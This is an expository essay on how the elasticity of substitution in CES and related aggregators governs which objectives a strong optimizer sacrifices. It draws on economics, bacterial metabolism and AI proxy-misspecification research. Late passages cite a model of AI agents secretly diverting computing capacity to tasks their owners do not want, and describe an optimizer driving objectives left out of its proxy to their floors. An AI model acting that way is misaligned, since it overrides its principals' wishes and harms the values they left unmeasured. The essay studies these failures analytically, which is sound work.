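# How substitutability between objectives shapes what a strong optimizer sacrifices

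## Aggregators and the elasticity of substitution

An agent with more than one objective needs a rule for how much of one makes up for the loss of another. Economists call this *substitution* and have studied it for about a century, asking how readily a household replaces butter with margarine or a firm replaces workers with machines. The same question comes up whenever someone combines several goals into one number and tries to maximize it. Engineers do this when they design a bridge for both cost and strength, as do researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, when they add up several rewards. A lenient rule lets a large enough gain on one objective make up for the near-total loss of another, while a strict rule doesn't allow this however large the gain. The choice of rule makes little difference when the agent can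 only change things slightly, but it matters a great deal once the agent can reach extreme outcomes.

Suppose a relief agency has a fixed budget to stock a remote camp with clean water and food, each measured in days of supply. Water and food are its *objectives*, the quantities that count towards how good an outcome is, and x₁ and x₂ are their respective levels. An *aggregator* is the function that combines these levels into one score, and a *weight* is a constant in that function that makes an objective count for more or less. The *frontier* is the set of combinations within the budget where the agency cannot increase one objective without reducing another. An optimum is a *corner solution* if at least one objective is at its lowest possible level (all food, no water) and an *interior solution* if none is. A *proxy* is the score an optimizer works on in place of what its *principal*, the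 person or body it acts for, values. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimizes it hard.

### Three aggregators and the family that contains them

Three aggregators recur in economics and engineering, and a fourth formula has all of them as special cases. For two objectives they are:

- weighted sum: U = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂
- Cobb-Douglas: U = x₁^a₁ · x₂^a₂, with a₁ + a₂ = 1
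- minimum, or Leontief: U = min(x₁/c₁, x₂/c₂), where the constants c₁ and c₂ set the scales
- constant elasticity of substitution (CES): U = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ at most 1 and not 0

If the camp holds 10 days of water and 100 days of food, the weighted sum with weights of one half gives 55, Cobb-Douglas gives 31.6 and the minimum gives 10. The minimum is right for the camp because food can't replace water. If the two stocks were the same food in two warehouses, the sum would be right. Cobb-Douglas suits cases where each objective multiplies the value of the other, like the length and width of a field. A plot of 10 metres by 100 has the same area as a square with sides of 31.6 metres, and doubling one side exactly offsets halving the other.

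The CES formula becomes each of these as ρ changes. At ρ = 1 the powers drop out, leaving the weighted sum. At ρ = 0 the exponent 1/ρ is undefined, but the formula has a limit as ρ approaches 0. Taking logarithms gives ln U = (1/ρ) · ln(a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ). For small ρ, x^ρ is close to 1 + ρ ln x. If the weights sum to 1, the bracket is therefore close to 1 + ρ(a₁ ln x₁ + a₂ ln x₂), and its logarithm is close to ρ(a₁ ln x₁ + a₂ ln x₂). The ρ cancels against the 1/ρ in front, which leaves ln U = a₁ ln x₁ + a₂ ln x₂, the logarithm of Cobb-Douglas. If the weights sum to 2 instead, ln U also contains the term (ln 2)/ρ, so the score goes to infinity as ρ approaches 0 from above and to zero as ρ approaches 0 from below.

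For ρ towards minus infinity, pull the smaller level, m, out of the bracket:

U = m · (a₁(x₁/m)^ρ + a₂(x₂/m)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The term for the smaller objective equals its weight, because 1 to any power is 1, and the other term goes to 0. The bracket therefore approaches a positive constant, and because the exponent 1/ρ goes to 0, the whole factor goes to 1. So U tends to m, and the weights drop out. *Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization* (Lampariello, Sagratella and colleagues, 2024) writes the Leontief function with a weight on each level. Such weights remain in the limit only if they are raised to the power ρ along with the level, as a unit of measurement is. The agency applies a weight in this way when it divides litres of water by the litres the camp drinks in a day.

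Under the minimum, extra food adds nothing to the score while water is the shorter stock, so the agency can achieve the highest possible score without making every available improvement. Lampariello and colleagues therefore prove only that the minimum's optimum is *weakly* Pareto optimal, which means that no reachable alternative is better on every objective, though one may be better on some and worse on none. With positive weights, the optima of the weighted sum, Cobb-Douglas and CES are all Pareto optimal in the full sense.

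The elasticity is older than the CES formula. According to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*, John Hicks in 1932 and Joan Robinson in 1933 independently introduced it to measure how easily one factor of production can replace another. Robert Solow used the CES form in growth theory in 1956, and it spread after a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Solow. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, credited that paper with having "first popularized" the form.

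Mathematicians call the same formula, with weights that sum to 1, the power mean of order ρ. Order 1 is the ordinary average, order 0 is the geometric mean, and order −1 is the harmonic mean. For fixed levels and weights, the power mean falls as ρ falls, unless all the levels are equal, in which case it stays the same. A lower ρ therefore penalizes unequal levels more heavily. Anthony Atkinson built his 1970 measure of income inequality on this property. He took the income that would give the same score if everybody had it, divided it by the average income, and subtracted the result from 1. His parameter for aversion to inequality is 1 − ρ. For two people with incomes of 10 and 100, the measure is 0 at ρ = 1, 0.43 at ρ = 0 and 0.67 at ρ = −1. At ρ = 0, the pair could give up 43% of their joint income and keep the same power mean if they split the rest equally.

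### The exchange rate between objectives

The parameter ρ is convenient for algebra, but the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), is more intuitive because it measures how readily the aggregator allows one objective to be traded for another.

Take a little away from the first objective and ask how much of the second would restore the score. The answer, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution, is the slope of U in x₁ divided by its slope in x₂. For CES, the slope in either objective is aᵢxᵢ^(ρ−1) times a factor common to both. The common factor cancels, and since 1 − ρ is 1/σ,

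exchange rate = (a₁/a₂) · (x₂/x₁)^(1/σ)

With equal weights, one unit of the scarce objective is worth (x₂/x₁)^(1/σ) units of the plentiful one. Hicks's and Robinson's concept gives the same relation in reverse, from the exchange rate to the ratio. The HET Website defines the elasticity as the percentage change in the proportions of two inputs that goes with a change in their marginal rate of substitution. In the formula above, a 1% higher exchange rate goes with a σ% higher ratio x₂/x₁ at any starting point, which is why the family is called "constant elasticity". Other aggregators can have an elasticity that varies from point to point.

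The table shows this for equal weights. The scores are for levels of 10 and 100. The last three columns show how many units of the plentiful objective are worth one unit of the scarce one when the plentiful one is twice, ten times and a hundred times as large.

| Aggregator | ρ | σ | Score of (10, 100) | Rate at 2 to 1 | Rate at 10 to 1 | Rate at 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1 | infinite | 55 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
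| CES | 0.5 | 2 | 43.3 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0 | 1 | 31.6 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| CES (harmonic mean) | −1 | 0.5 | 18.2 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| CES | −3 | 0.25 | 12.6 | 16 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Minimum | minus infinity | 0 | 10 | no finite amount | no finite amount | no finite amount |

When the two levels are close, every row but the last gives a fairly similar exchange rate, and at equal levels the rate is 1 for every σ above zero. The rates differ more as the levels become more unequal. At ten to one, the exchange rate for the scarce objective is a thousand times higher at σ = 0.25 than at σ = 1. Someone who tested a score only on balanced cases would therefore be unlikely to discover its σ.

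These rates apply to small trades and understate how much the second objective must rise to offset a larger loss in the first. If the objectives again start at 10 and 100 and the first falls by one unit, the second has to rise by 11.1 units under Cobb-Douglas, slightly more than the table's 10. At σ = 0.5 the table's rate is 100, but no increase in the second objective can restore the original score of 18.2, because the harmonic mean of 9 and any number, however large, stays below 18.

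### Essential objectives

An objective is *essential* if the whole score falls to zero when that objective does, whatever the values of the others. Under CES with positive weights, every objective is essential when σ is 1 or less, and none is when σ is greater than 1.

The proof goes case by case. If σ lies between 0 and 1, ρ is negative. As x₁ falls to zero, x₁^ρ grows without bound, and so does the sum in the bracket. Raising that sum to the negative power 1/ρ brings the score to zero. This holds for any x₂, because the second term can only add to the sum. If σ = 1, the score is a product with x₁^a₁ as a factor, so it is zero when x₁ is zero. If σ = 0, the score is the lowest level, which is zero. If σ is greater than 1, ρ is positive, so the first term is zero at x₁ = 0 and the score is a₂^(1/ρ) · x₂, which is positive. With equal weights, no water and 100 days of food, the score is 25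 at σ = 2 and 50 under the weighted sum.

When σ is below 1, the level of each objective caps the score, which explains the impossible trade at σ = 0.5. Because ρ is negative, letting x₂ go to infinity only removes its term from the bracket, so U can never exceed a₁^(1/ρ) · x₁. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the score cannot exceed twice the level of the worst objective. Cobb-Douglas has no such cap. If one objective is cut to a tenth, a tenfold rise in an equally weighted other restores the score, and this trade can be repeated as long as something is left of the first. Choosing a product over a sum because "nothing can go to zero" therefore still allows an essential objective to lose nearly everything in trade, if the other can grow far enough.

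This property is useful in optimization. Lampariello and colleagues call a function a *barrier* if it takes one constant value wherever any objective is zero and a higher value wherever all are above zero. For these functions, that is the same as every objective being essential. Cobb-Douglas, the minimum and CES with negative ρ all qualify when the weights are positive. If the search starts where every objective is above zero and each step raises the score, it never reaches a point where one is zero. The algorithm therefore doesn't need a separate constraint to keep the objectives above zero, which it would need with a weighted sum.

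An optimizer may still keep a small amount of a nonessential objective, because for any finite σ the exchange rate rises without limit as x₁ approaches zero.

### Weights, attitudes to risk, and units

People often try to protect an objective by giving it more weight. This raises its exchange rate against other objectives, but the elasticity of substitution determines how that rate responds to scarcity. If a weighted sum gives water ten times the weight of food, a day of water is worth ten days of food whether the camp has a year of water left or an hour. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, a day of water is also worth 10 days of food when the camp has 10 days of water and 100 of food, but it is worth 1 when the camp has 50 days of each and 100 when it has 1 day of water and 100 of food.

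We can therefore infer very little about σ from a single choice. Lampariello and colleagues prove that, for convex problems (roughly, those where a blend of two options does at least as well as the blend of their results), every frontier point that improves on a fixed reference level in all objectives is optimal under a weighted sum, Cobb-Douglas, the minimum and CES, each with suitable weights. Anyone who tunes weights until the result looks right can do so with any of the four. Their results differ when prices or abilities later change and the weights stay fixed.

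With more than two objectives, the CES formula gives every pair the same σ, which is often too crude. Economists avoid this by nesting. For example, they combine rice and beans into "food" with a high σ, then combine food and water into one score with a low σ.

The elasticity of substitution describes how an agent trades one objective for another when outcomes are certain. It is separate from risk aversion, which concerns gambles over outcomes, although the mathematics looks similar. In the usual form of CES, doubling the levels of both objectives doubles U. *Lecture Notes on Constant Elasticity Functions* (Rutherford, 2002) calls this a "convenient cardinalization", meaning a choice of numerical scale, because what a consumer buys depends only on how U ranks the options. Suppose an agent can take a sure 10 of each objective or a coin flip between nothing and 20 of each. An agent that maximizes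 the average of U is indifferent, whether σ is 0.5 or 2. One that maximizes the average of √U refuses the flip, and one that maximizes the average of U² takes it. For a given σ, all three would make the same trades between objectives under certainty.

A well-known economic model gives the two attitudes separate parameters. Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, set out the preferences that Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin popularized in 1989, in which the value of a stream of consumption is

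V = ((1 − β)C^α + β(E(V′^γ))^(α/γ))^(1/α)

Here C is consumption now, V′ is the value from the next period on, E is the expectation over what may happen, and β sets the agent's patience. The formula is a CES aggregator whose two objectives are the present and the future. The exponent α corresponds to ρ, so the elasticity between present and future is 1/(1 − α), while γ governs risk aversion. An example in Sargent and Stachurski's code sets α = 0.75 and γ = −2. The elasticity is then 4, so the agent is quite willing to move consumption between periods, but it is also markedly risk-averse. If α and γ are equal, the two powers cancel and the model reduces to ordinary discounted expected utility, where a single number determines both the elasticity and risk aversion. Economists use this special case so often that it probably explains much of the confusion between the two.

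The elasticity of substitution between two objectives depends on how each one is measured. The weighted sum of logarithms a₁ ln x₁ + a₂ ln x₂ is the logarithm of a Cobb-Douglas aggregator, so it ranks all outcomes in the same order as Cobb-Douglas. An engineer who adds log-probabilities is therefore multiplying probabilities, and every one of them is essential. More generally, any CES aggregator with ρ between 0 and 1 ranks outcomes as a weighted sum does if each objective is measured by x^ρ instead of x. Calling an aggregator "additive", or saying that two objectives have an elasticity of 2, means nothing until the measures are specified.

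Changing units from litres to gallons multiplies a level by a constant, which shifts the effective weights (or, under the minimum, may change which objective is lowest) but leaves σ unchanged. Moving the zero has a larger effect. If the agency decides that the camp must always hold 9 days of water in reserve and counts only what lies above that, a stock of 10 days becomes a level of 1. With 100 days of food in stock, the Cobb-Douglas exchange rate then rises from 10 to 100 days of food per day of water, and the score reaches zero when 9 days of water remain. Lampariello and colleagues build such a zero into their method by measuring each objective as its improvement on a disagreement point, a term from bargaining theory for the result each party is left with if talks fail. With an essential aggregator, the choice of that point determines which losses are intolerable.

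CES is harder to apply to negative levels, because a fractional power of a negative number is generally not a real number. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) met this problem in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, which uses CES to make learning agents care about each other's rewards. The agents play games in which they gather apples for +1 each and can fine one another 50 points, so rewards often fall below zero. The paper aggregates the positive rewards and the sizes of the negative ones separately, entering a zero for each agent that has no reward of that sign, and subtracts the second result from the first. When ρ is negative, a single zero makes the whole aggregate zero. If one agent is at +100 and the other at −1, both aggregates contain a zero, so the total is zero, just as it would be at +100 and −1,000.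 (The paper describes ρ = 0 as indifference to inequality, but by its own formula that is ρ = 1, and ρ = 0 is already Cobb-Douglas.)

Wei and colleagues' agents also collect apples at different moments. With ρ at or below zero, a score computed at each step would be zero whenever only one of two agents had just picked an apple, so they apply the formula to each agent's discounted total of future rewards instead. The length of time over which an objective accumulates is also part of its unit of measurement, and under an essential aggregator it can determine whether the objective's level is zero.

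## What is sacrificed when every objective is counted

Suppose the relief agency's aggregator includes every objective and has the correct weights and σ. The agency may still give up nearly all of one objective when it optimizes hard, and it will be right to do so by its own standard. Whether this happens depends on σ and on what makes the optimizer strong.

### More resources and uneven skill

The simplest frontier is a straight line. The agency has a budget B, and one unit of objective i costs pᵢ, which may stand for money, hours or computing time. At an interior optimum, the exchange rate between two objectives equals the ratio of their prices. Otherwise the agency could raise the score by buying slightly more of one and slightly less of the other. Under CES this means

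(a₁/a₂) · (x₂/x₁)^(1/σ) = p₁/p₂

Solving for x₁/x₂ and substituting into the budget gives the standard CES demand formula, which holds for any number of objectives:

xᵢ = B(aᵢ/pᵢ)^σ / Σⱼ aⱼ^σ pⱼ^(1−σ)

The formula works for any finite σ above zero, and as σ approaches zero it gives the optimum under an unscaled minimum. Under a weighted sum, the agency spends the whole budget on the objective with the highest aᵢ/pᵢ. If two objectives tie for the highest, every split between them is equally good.

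An optimizer can become stronger by having more resources. The budget B multiplies the whole formula, so a budget a thousand times larger buys a thousand times as much of every objective. Adding resources alone therefore doesn't reduce any objective, although one that a weighted sum has left at zero stays there. The proportions can change with the budget if the agency counts only what it holds above a fixed reserve, because a small budget then goes mostly to the reserves.

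An optimizer can also become better at producing one objective than another, which lowers one price relative to the rest. The demand formula gives the effect on the ratio of levels and on the ratio of spending:

- levels: x₁/x₂ = (a₁p₂ / a₂p₁)^σ
- spending: p₁x₁/(p₂x₂) = (a₁/a₂)^σ · (p₂/p₁)^(σ−1)

When objective 1 becomes cheaper, its level rises relative to that of objective 2 at every σ above zero. But the spending ratio has the exponent σ − 1, so money moves towards objective 1 only if σ is greater than 1. If σ is less than 1, money moves towards objective 2, even though the agency has improved only at objective 1.

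Suppose objective 1 is water and objective 2 is food, with equal weights, a budget of 100 and both prices at 1. For every finite σ, the agency buys 50 days of each. Under the sum, 50 of each is one of many equally good splits. A new well then cuts the price of water to 0.01. The last column of the table shows the score the agency would approach as the price of water fell to zero.

| Aggregator | σ | Days of water | Days of food | Score | Score as water becomes free |
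|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | infinite | 10,000 | 0 | 5,000 | no limit |
| CES | 2 | 9,901 | 0.99 | 2,525 | no limit |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 5,000 | 50 | 500 | no limit |
| CES | 0.5 | 909 | 90.9 | 165 | 200 |
| Minimum | 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 |

The same well nearly eliminates food at σ = 2 and nearly doubles it under the minimum. Cheaper water has two opposing effects on food. It frees money that the agency can spend on food, since 50 days of water now cost 0.50 instead of 50. It also makes each day of food cost as much as 100 days of water, which favors buying water instead. At σ = 1 the two effects cancel, so food stays at 50. Getting better at one objective therefore reduces the other only if σ exceeds 1.

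The size of the skill gap matters too. If the well had only halved the price of water, food would have fallen from 50 to 33 at σ = 2 and risen from 50 to 59 at σ = 0.5. But under the weighted sum, food would have fallen to zero even if water had become 1% cheaper.

At σ = 2 the agency loses nothing, by its own score, when it gives up the food. If it had kept 50 days of food and spent the rest on water, the score would have been 1,512 instead of 2,525. Giving up the food is absurd because the true σ for food and water is close to zero, but a household that can heat its home with either of two fuels is sensible to drop the expensive one.

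More resources can offset uneven skill, but it may take a lot of them. At σ = 2, the agency would need a budget of 5,050 to return to 50 days of food after the price change, and under the weighted sum no budget would be large enough.

### Labour and the cost disease

Economists found the same arithmetic when they studied economies whose industries improve at different rates. There, labour is the budget, and the price of a good is the labour needed to make one unit.

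Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into a progressive sector, where output per hour keeps growing, and a stagnant sector, where it does not. For example, a half-hour horn quintet always takes five players half an hour. In the model, both sectors pay the same wage, so the cost of stagnant output rises without limit relative to that of progressive output. Economists call this "Baumol's cost disease".

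In one of the two cases Baumol worked out, people keep dividing their spending between the two outputs in the same proportions, which corresponds to σ = 1. The number of workers in each sector then stays constant, so the economy produces as many horn quintets as before, just as the camp keeps its 50 days of food. The ratio of stagnant to progressive output still falls towards zero. Baumol concluded that stagnant activities tend to decline and "perhaps, ultimately, to vanish", but the derivation only shows that they vanish relative to everything else.

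In the other case, society keeps the ratio of the two outputs fixed (σ = 0), and nearly all labour ends up in the stagnant sector. If half the workers start there and productivity in the progressive sector grows by 2% a year, then after about 230 years the progressive sector is 100 times as productive and 99% of workers are in the stagnant sector. This matches the share of the budget spent on food under the minimum.

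Baumol observed that large stately houses had almost disappeared as running them became more expensive, while higher education took a growing share of income. He attributed this growth partly to people wanting more education as they became richer. A CES function cannot represent that effect because it keeps the proportions between goods constant when only income changes.

Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, extended the analysis to any number of sectors and added capital. Consumers in their model have CES preferences. For any two sectors i and j that produce only consumption goods, with productivity growing at rates gᵢ and gⱼ,

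- employment in i grows faster than employment in j by (1 − σ)(gⱼ − gᵢ)
- consumption of i grows faster than consumption of j by σ(gᵢ − gⱼ)

If σ is one third and productivity grows 3 percentage points faster in i than in j, employment grows 2 points faster in j, while consumption grows 1 point faster in i. In the version published three years later, Ngai and Pissarides (2007) write that when σ is below 1, labour that makes consumption goods gradually moves to the sector with the slowest productivity growth, until every other sector has at most a trivial share of it.

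The 2004 version also covers σ above 1, where labour moves to the fastest-improving sectors instead. Output in a slow sector may then shrink until the sector disappears, which cannot happen on the model's long-run growth path if σ is 1 or less. Even when σ is above 1, output in a slow sector may not shrink, because the economy also accumulates capital, which raises output in every sector.

Ngai and Pissarides compared growth in employment shares with growth in prices for 13 US consumption sectors between 1977 and 2001. Labour moved towards the sectors whose prices were rising fastest. The average slope was 0.67, which would imply a σ of about 0.33. They consider this only a rough indication, because prices and employment affect each other and the comparison controls for nothing else.

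When σ is below 1, exceptional skill at some tasks also eventually adds almost nothing to the overall result, as the last column of the table shows. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call tasks that combine this way "weak links". They model the US economy as a CES aggregate of tasks done by people or machines. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the gain came from moving more tasks to machines. The estimate rests on an assumed σ below 1 and on ChatGPT's classification of which tasks were automated when. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do extremely fast, though people still have to decide which matrix to invert.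 He adds that weak links may also make the risks from AI arrive sooner, since damage to a single link can do great harm.

The threshold at σ = 1 tells us where shared resources go, but other responses can have a different threshold. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divert some computing capacity from useful work to tasks that the owners don't want. Suppose the economy produces software and devices, and useful AI work on devices expands. Labour moves towards software if σ is below 1 and towards devices if it is above 1. Software becomes relatively more expensive either way, which gives the software agent a reason to return capacity to useful work, while higher wages push the other way. If the expansion comes from extra computing capacity for devices, the price effect is stronger as long as σ is below 1 + 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the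 exponent on labour in the production function. With ℓ at 0.4, as in Pinter's main numerical example, that threshold is 3.5. (The comparison holds the economy-wide risk of losses from AI fixed.)

### The shape of the frontier

A straight frontier assumes that each unit of an objective costs as much as the last. This is often false. Consider a musician who divides a year of practice between piano and violin, and let x₁ and x₂ be the skill achieved on each, with 1 as the level that a full year would bring. A convenient family of frontiers is

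x₁^θ + x₂^θ = 1

where x₁^θ and x₂^θ are the shares of the year spent on each instrument. If θ = 2, returns diminish: half a year brings 71% of the skill that a full year would, and the frontier bulges outwards. If θ = 1/2, half a year brings only 25%, and the frontier bends inwards, so specialization pays. At θ = 1 the frontier is straight.

Whether the musician should specialize depends on both θ and ρ. The share of time spent on instrument i is zᵢ = xᵢ^θ. In terms of these shares, the frontier is the line z₁ + z₂ = 1, and each term aᵢxᵢ^ρ of the CES aggregator becomes aᵢzᵢ^(ρ/θ). This is a CES problem with a linear budget and the exponent ρ/θ in place of ρ. It has an interior optimum when the exponent is below 1, so the musician should practise both instruments if ρ is less than θ.

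With θ = 1/2 and equal weights, the optimum differs sharply between aggregators:

- Under a weighted sum (ρ = 1), the optimum is a corner, such as (1, 0). It scores 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the balanced point (1/4, 1/4).
- Under the geometric mean (ρ = 0), the balanced point is optimal and scores 0.25, while the corners score zero.
- At σ = 2, ρ is 1/2 and equals θ. Every point on the frontier scores 0.25, so the musician has no reason to prefer one to another.

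If θ is 2 instead, even the weighted sum has a balanced optimum, with 0.71 on each instrument. Knowing whether a solution is balanced or at a corner is therefore not enough to tell whether the aggregator is a sum or something stricter.

On the inward-bending frontier, no choice of weights puts the optimum of a weighted sum in the middle. As the weight on the piano rises, the optimum stays at all violin until the weights are equal, then jumps to all piano. Lampariello and colleagues' proof that suitable weights make the four aggregators interchangeable depends on convexity, which rules out frontiers of this shape. When only the average matters, an agent can sometimes straighten such a frontier by alternating between its two ends, as reinforcement learning policies often can.

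The frontier's shape also affects how much an objective loses to uneven skill. Suppose every hour of piano practice brings the musician 100 times the skill it did before. At σ = 2 on the outward-bulging frontier with θ = 2, violin skill falls from 0.71 to 0.21, or 30% of its former level, whereas food in the camp kept 2% at the same σ. Under the weighted sum, violin skill falls to 0.01 but not to zero. If the optimum is interior, whether violin skill rises or falls still depends only on whether σ is below or above 1. Under Cobb-Douglas, the musician doesn't change the practice schedule.

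Learning by doing can bend a frontier inwards. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy where capital becomes more productive at a task as data from doing that task accumulate. Productivity is fD^η, where D is the stock of data, η is between 0 and 1, and f measures how useful the data are for that task. At each moment, capital goes to the automated tasks in proportion to productivity^(σ−1), the same exponent as in the spending rule above, and this allocation affects how productive capital later becomes at each task.

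The musician's condition determines when this feedback can grow without limit. If a task always receives the same share k of capital, its data D grow at the rate fkD^η. Integrating from a small initial stock gives a level of D proportional to k^(1/(1−η)), so the long-run frontier has θ = 1 − η. The condition ρ < θ then becomes σ < 1/η, the threshold Farboodi and colleagues derive for tasks that don't share data. Below this threshold, the ratio of data between two tasks settles at (f₁/f₂)^(σ/(1−ση)). Above it, the ratio can grow without limit because the stronger task attracts more capital, which strengthens it further.

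Even below the threshold, the imbalance can be large. With η = 0.5, the threshold is σ = 2. If one task's data are twice as useful as another's, the first task gets 4 times as much data as the second at σ = 1 and 64 times as much at σ = 1.5.

Planning ahead strengthens the tendency on either side of the threshold. In the model, a planner who accounts for future learning initially gives data-poor tasks more capital than the market does if σ is below 1/η, and less if σ is above it. Transfer between tasks works against runaway specialization. If data from each task help with others, and these links connect every pair of tasks directly or through other tasks, the long-run balance returns whatever the values of σ and η.

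### How bacteria choose between sugars

In the 1940s Jacques Monod grew the bacterium *E. coli* on a mixture of glucose and lactose. The cells used up the glucose, stopped growing for a while and then started on the lactose. *Rethinking the Choice Behavior of Sugar Metabolism in Bacteria* (Varner, 2026) explains this pattern as a corner solution. A cell needs a different enzyme for each sugar and has a limited capacity to make enzymes. If growth is a weighted sum of the enzyme levels and the budget is linear, the cell grows best by making only the enzyme with the highest growth return per unit of capacity. When that sugar runs out, the optimum jumps to another corner, and growth pauses while the new enzyme builds up.

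An older model of the same behaviour uses a "matching law", under which the cell divides its capacity among the enzymes in proportion to the growth that each sugar currently supports. Varner shows that this division maximizes a Cobb-Douglas aggregator with those growth rates as weights. The matching law thus corresponds to σ = 1 and the other rule to an infinite σ, although the two rules also use different weights.

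The cell loses little by specializing here because the sugars are close substitutes as sources of growth. The choice of corner, however, is sensitive to small differences in return. Varner varied the model's parameters at random by up to 25% in 10,000 trials. Glucose remained preferable to lactose in all of them and to xylose in 87.6%, but to fructose, whose return is close to its own, in only 67.5%. When Varner raised the background production of the fructose enzyme until the two returns were equal, the simulated cell used both sugars over the same period by switching rapidly between the two corners, since the solver never returned a mixture.

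Both rules fit the growth of another bacterium, *Klebsiella oxytoca*, about equally well. On glucose and xylose, the typical error in the logarithm of cell mass was 0.042 for the linear rule and 0.046 for the matching law. The fit is not an independent test, because Varner had tuned some parameters by hand to the same curves. However, the predicted order in which the bacterium uses the sugars came from experiments on one sugar at a time. Telling the two rules apart would require measuring the enzymes over time.

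The growth curves are similar partly because the simulated cells also used the sugars in sequence under the matching law. In the simulation with glucose and fructose, they had consumed less than 1% of the fructose by the time the glucose ran out. The matching law divides capacity proportionally at each moment, but its weights depend on how much of each enzyme the cell already has. The sugar with the higher return gets more enzyme, which raises its return further. With fixed weights, Cobb-Douglas would have given each enzyme a constant share of capacity. An objective can dwindle even at σ = 1 when its weight falls along with its level.

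## What is lost when an objective is left out

In the last section, the relief agency counted both water and food, and it gave up food only when the trade raised its aggregate score. Suppose now that donors judge the agency on water alone, because water is easy to meter. Food still matters to the people in the camp, but it adds nothing to the score, and every dollar spent on it could have bought water. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is a problem if somebody cares about one of them. The size of the loss depends mostly on how well the other objectives can make up for the missing one, and on how far the missing one can fall.

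### Why an omitted objective falls to its floor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this pattern into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a human values L attributes of the world, which this report calls objectives. The human's true utility U and a cost function C both increase with each objective. A state of the world is feasible if C is at most 0 and no objective is below its floor. The human can't change the world directly, so a robot acts instead. Its proxy for U depends on only J of the L objectives, where J < L. The robot moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible, and the model assumes nothing else about its route.

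If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted objective is at its floor there. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on it. This would free resources to raise an objective that the proxy does count. The proxy would then go up, so the robot could not have already reached the best state by that measure.

This argument works no matter how the proxy combines the objectives it includes. A proxy that takes the minimum of nine objectives protects each of the nine from the others, but a tenth that it omits still falls to its floor. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* supports Russell's remark with the fundamental theorem of linear programming, which places an optimum at a corner of the feasible region when the objective function and constraints are all linear, but omitted objectives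 fall to their floors even without linearity.

The theorem depends on the assumption that the cost C rises with every objective, so lowering any of them always frees resources. This excludes cases where an omitted objective helps to produce a counted one. For example, a farmer who counts only the harvest won't let all the soil wash away, but will look after it only as far as the harvest requires. The theorem also describes only where the robot ends up, not how soon the omitted objectives decline.

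### When the loss outweighs the gain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that this result "is not surprising, and may not even be suboptimal". If the agency keeps the same food in two equally expensive warehouses and counts only the food in one, it will empty the other and nobody will go hungry.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which leaving out an objective can do unlimited damage. For every level of true utility u, the set of states that would be feasible without the floors and are worth at least u must be *compact*, meaning that it includes its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. They prove that this condition holds exactly when, for any u, any proxy and any omitted objective, optimizing the proxy leaves true utility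 no higher than u as long as the omitted objective's floor is low enough.

The useful half of the proof repeats the earlier argument. If the set of states worth at least u is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted objective slightly to raise a counted one, provided the omitted objective is above its floor. This gives a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so the robot's final state must lie outside the set and be worth less than u.

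Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four levels. The squares of the levels can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer therefore builds the proxy from revenue and engagement alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started, and that the same eventually happens for every possible pair of counted objectives.

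In one example, revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being start at 6 each. True utility is the sum of the four levels, so it starts at 16, and these levels use 80 units of attention. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, the robot raises both and, once the spare attention runs out, takes attention away from diversity and well-being. When all four levels reach 5, true utility is 20, the highest possible. The proxy can still rise, so the robot continues until revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and the other two are at zero, which lowers true utility to 14.1.

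The four objectives are perfect substitutes in this example, so the loss comes entirely from the curved constraint. Each further increase in revenue takes more attention than the last, while the first small increases in diversity would have taken very little. If the constraint had been linear, with the four levels adding up to at most 20, the robot would have put all 20 into revenue and engagement, and true utility would also have been 20.

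We can also measure each objective in the same example by the attention it uses, which is the square of its level. The constraint is then linear, and true utility is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, which ranks outcomes exactly as CES does with σ = 2. Whether we attribute the loss to a curved frontier or to limited substitutability therefore depends partly on the units, as does the elasticity itself (see the first section).

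The example can't show unlimited damage, because squaring a level gives a sensible cost only when the level is zero or higher. Zero is therefore the natural floor, and true utility ends at 14.1 wherever it started. If all four levels had started at 3, for a total of 12, optimizing the incomplete proxy would have left the designer better off.

### Holding the rest fixed, or changing the proxy

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is a robot that leaves every omitted objective at its starting level. If the proxy is true utility with the omitted objectives held fixed at those levels, it equals true utility in every state the robot can reach, so raising the proxy also raises true utility. In the example, the robot would leave diversity and well-being at 6 and raise revenue and engagement to 3.74 each, for a total of 19.5.

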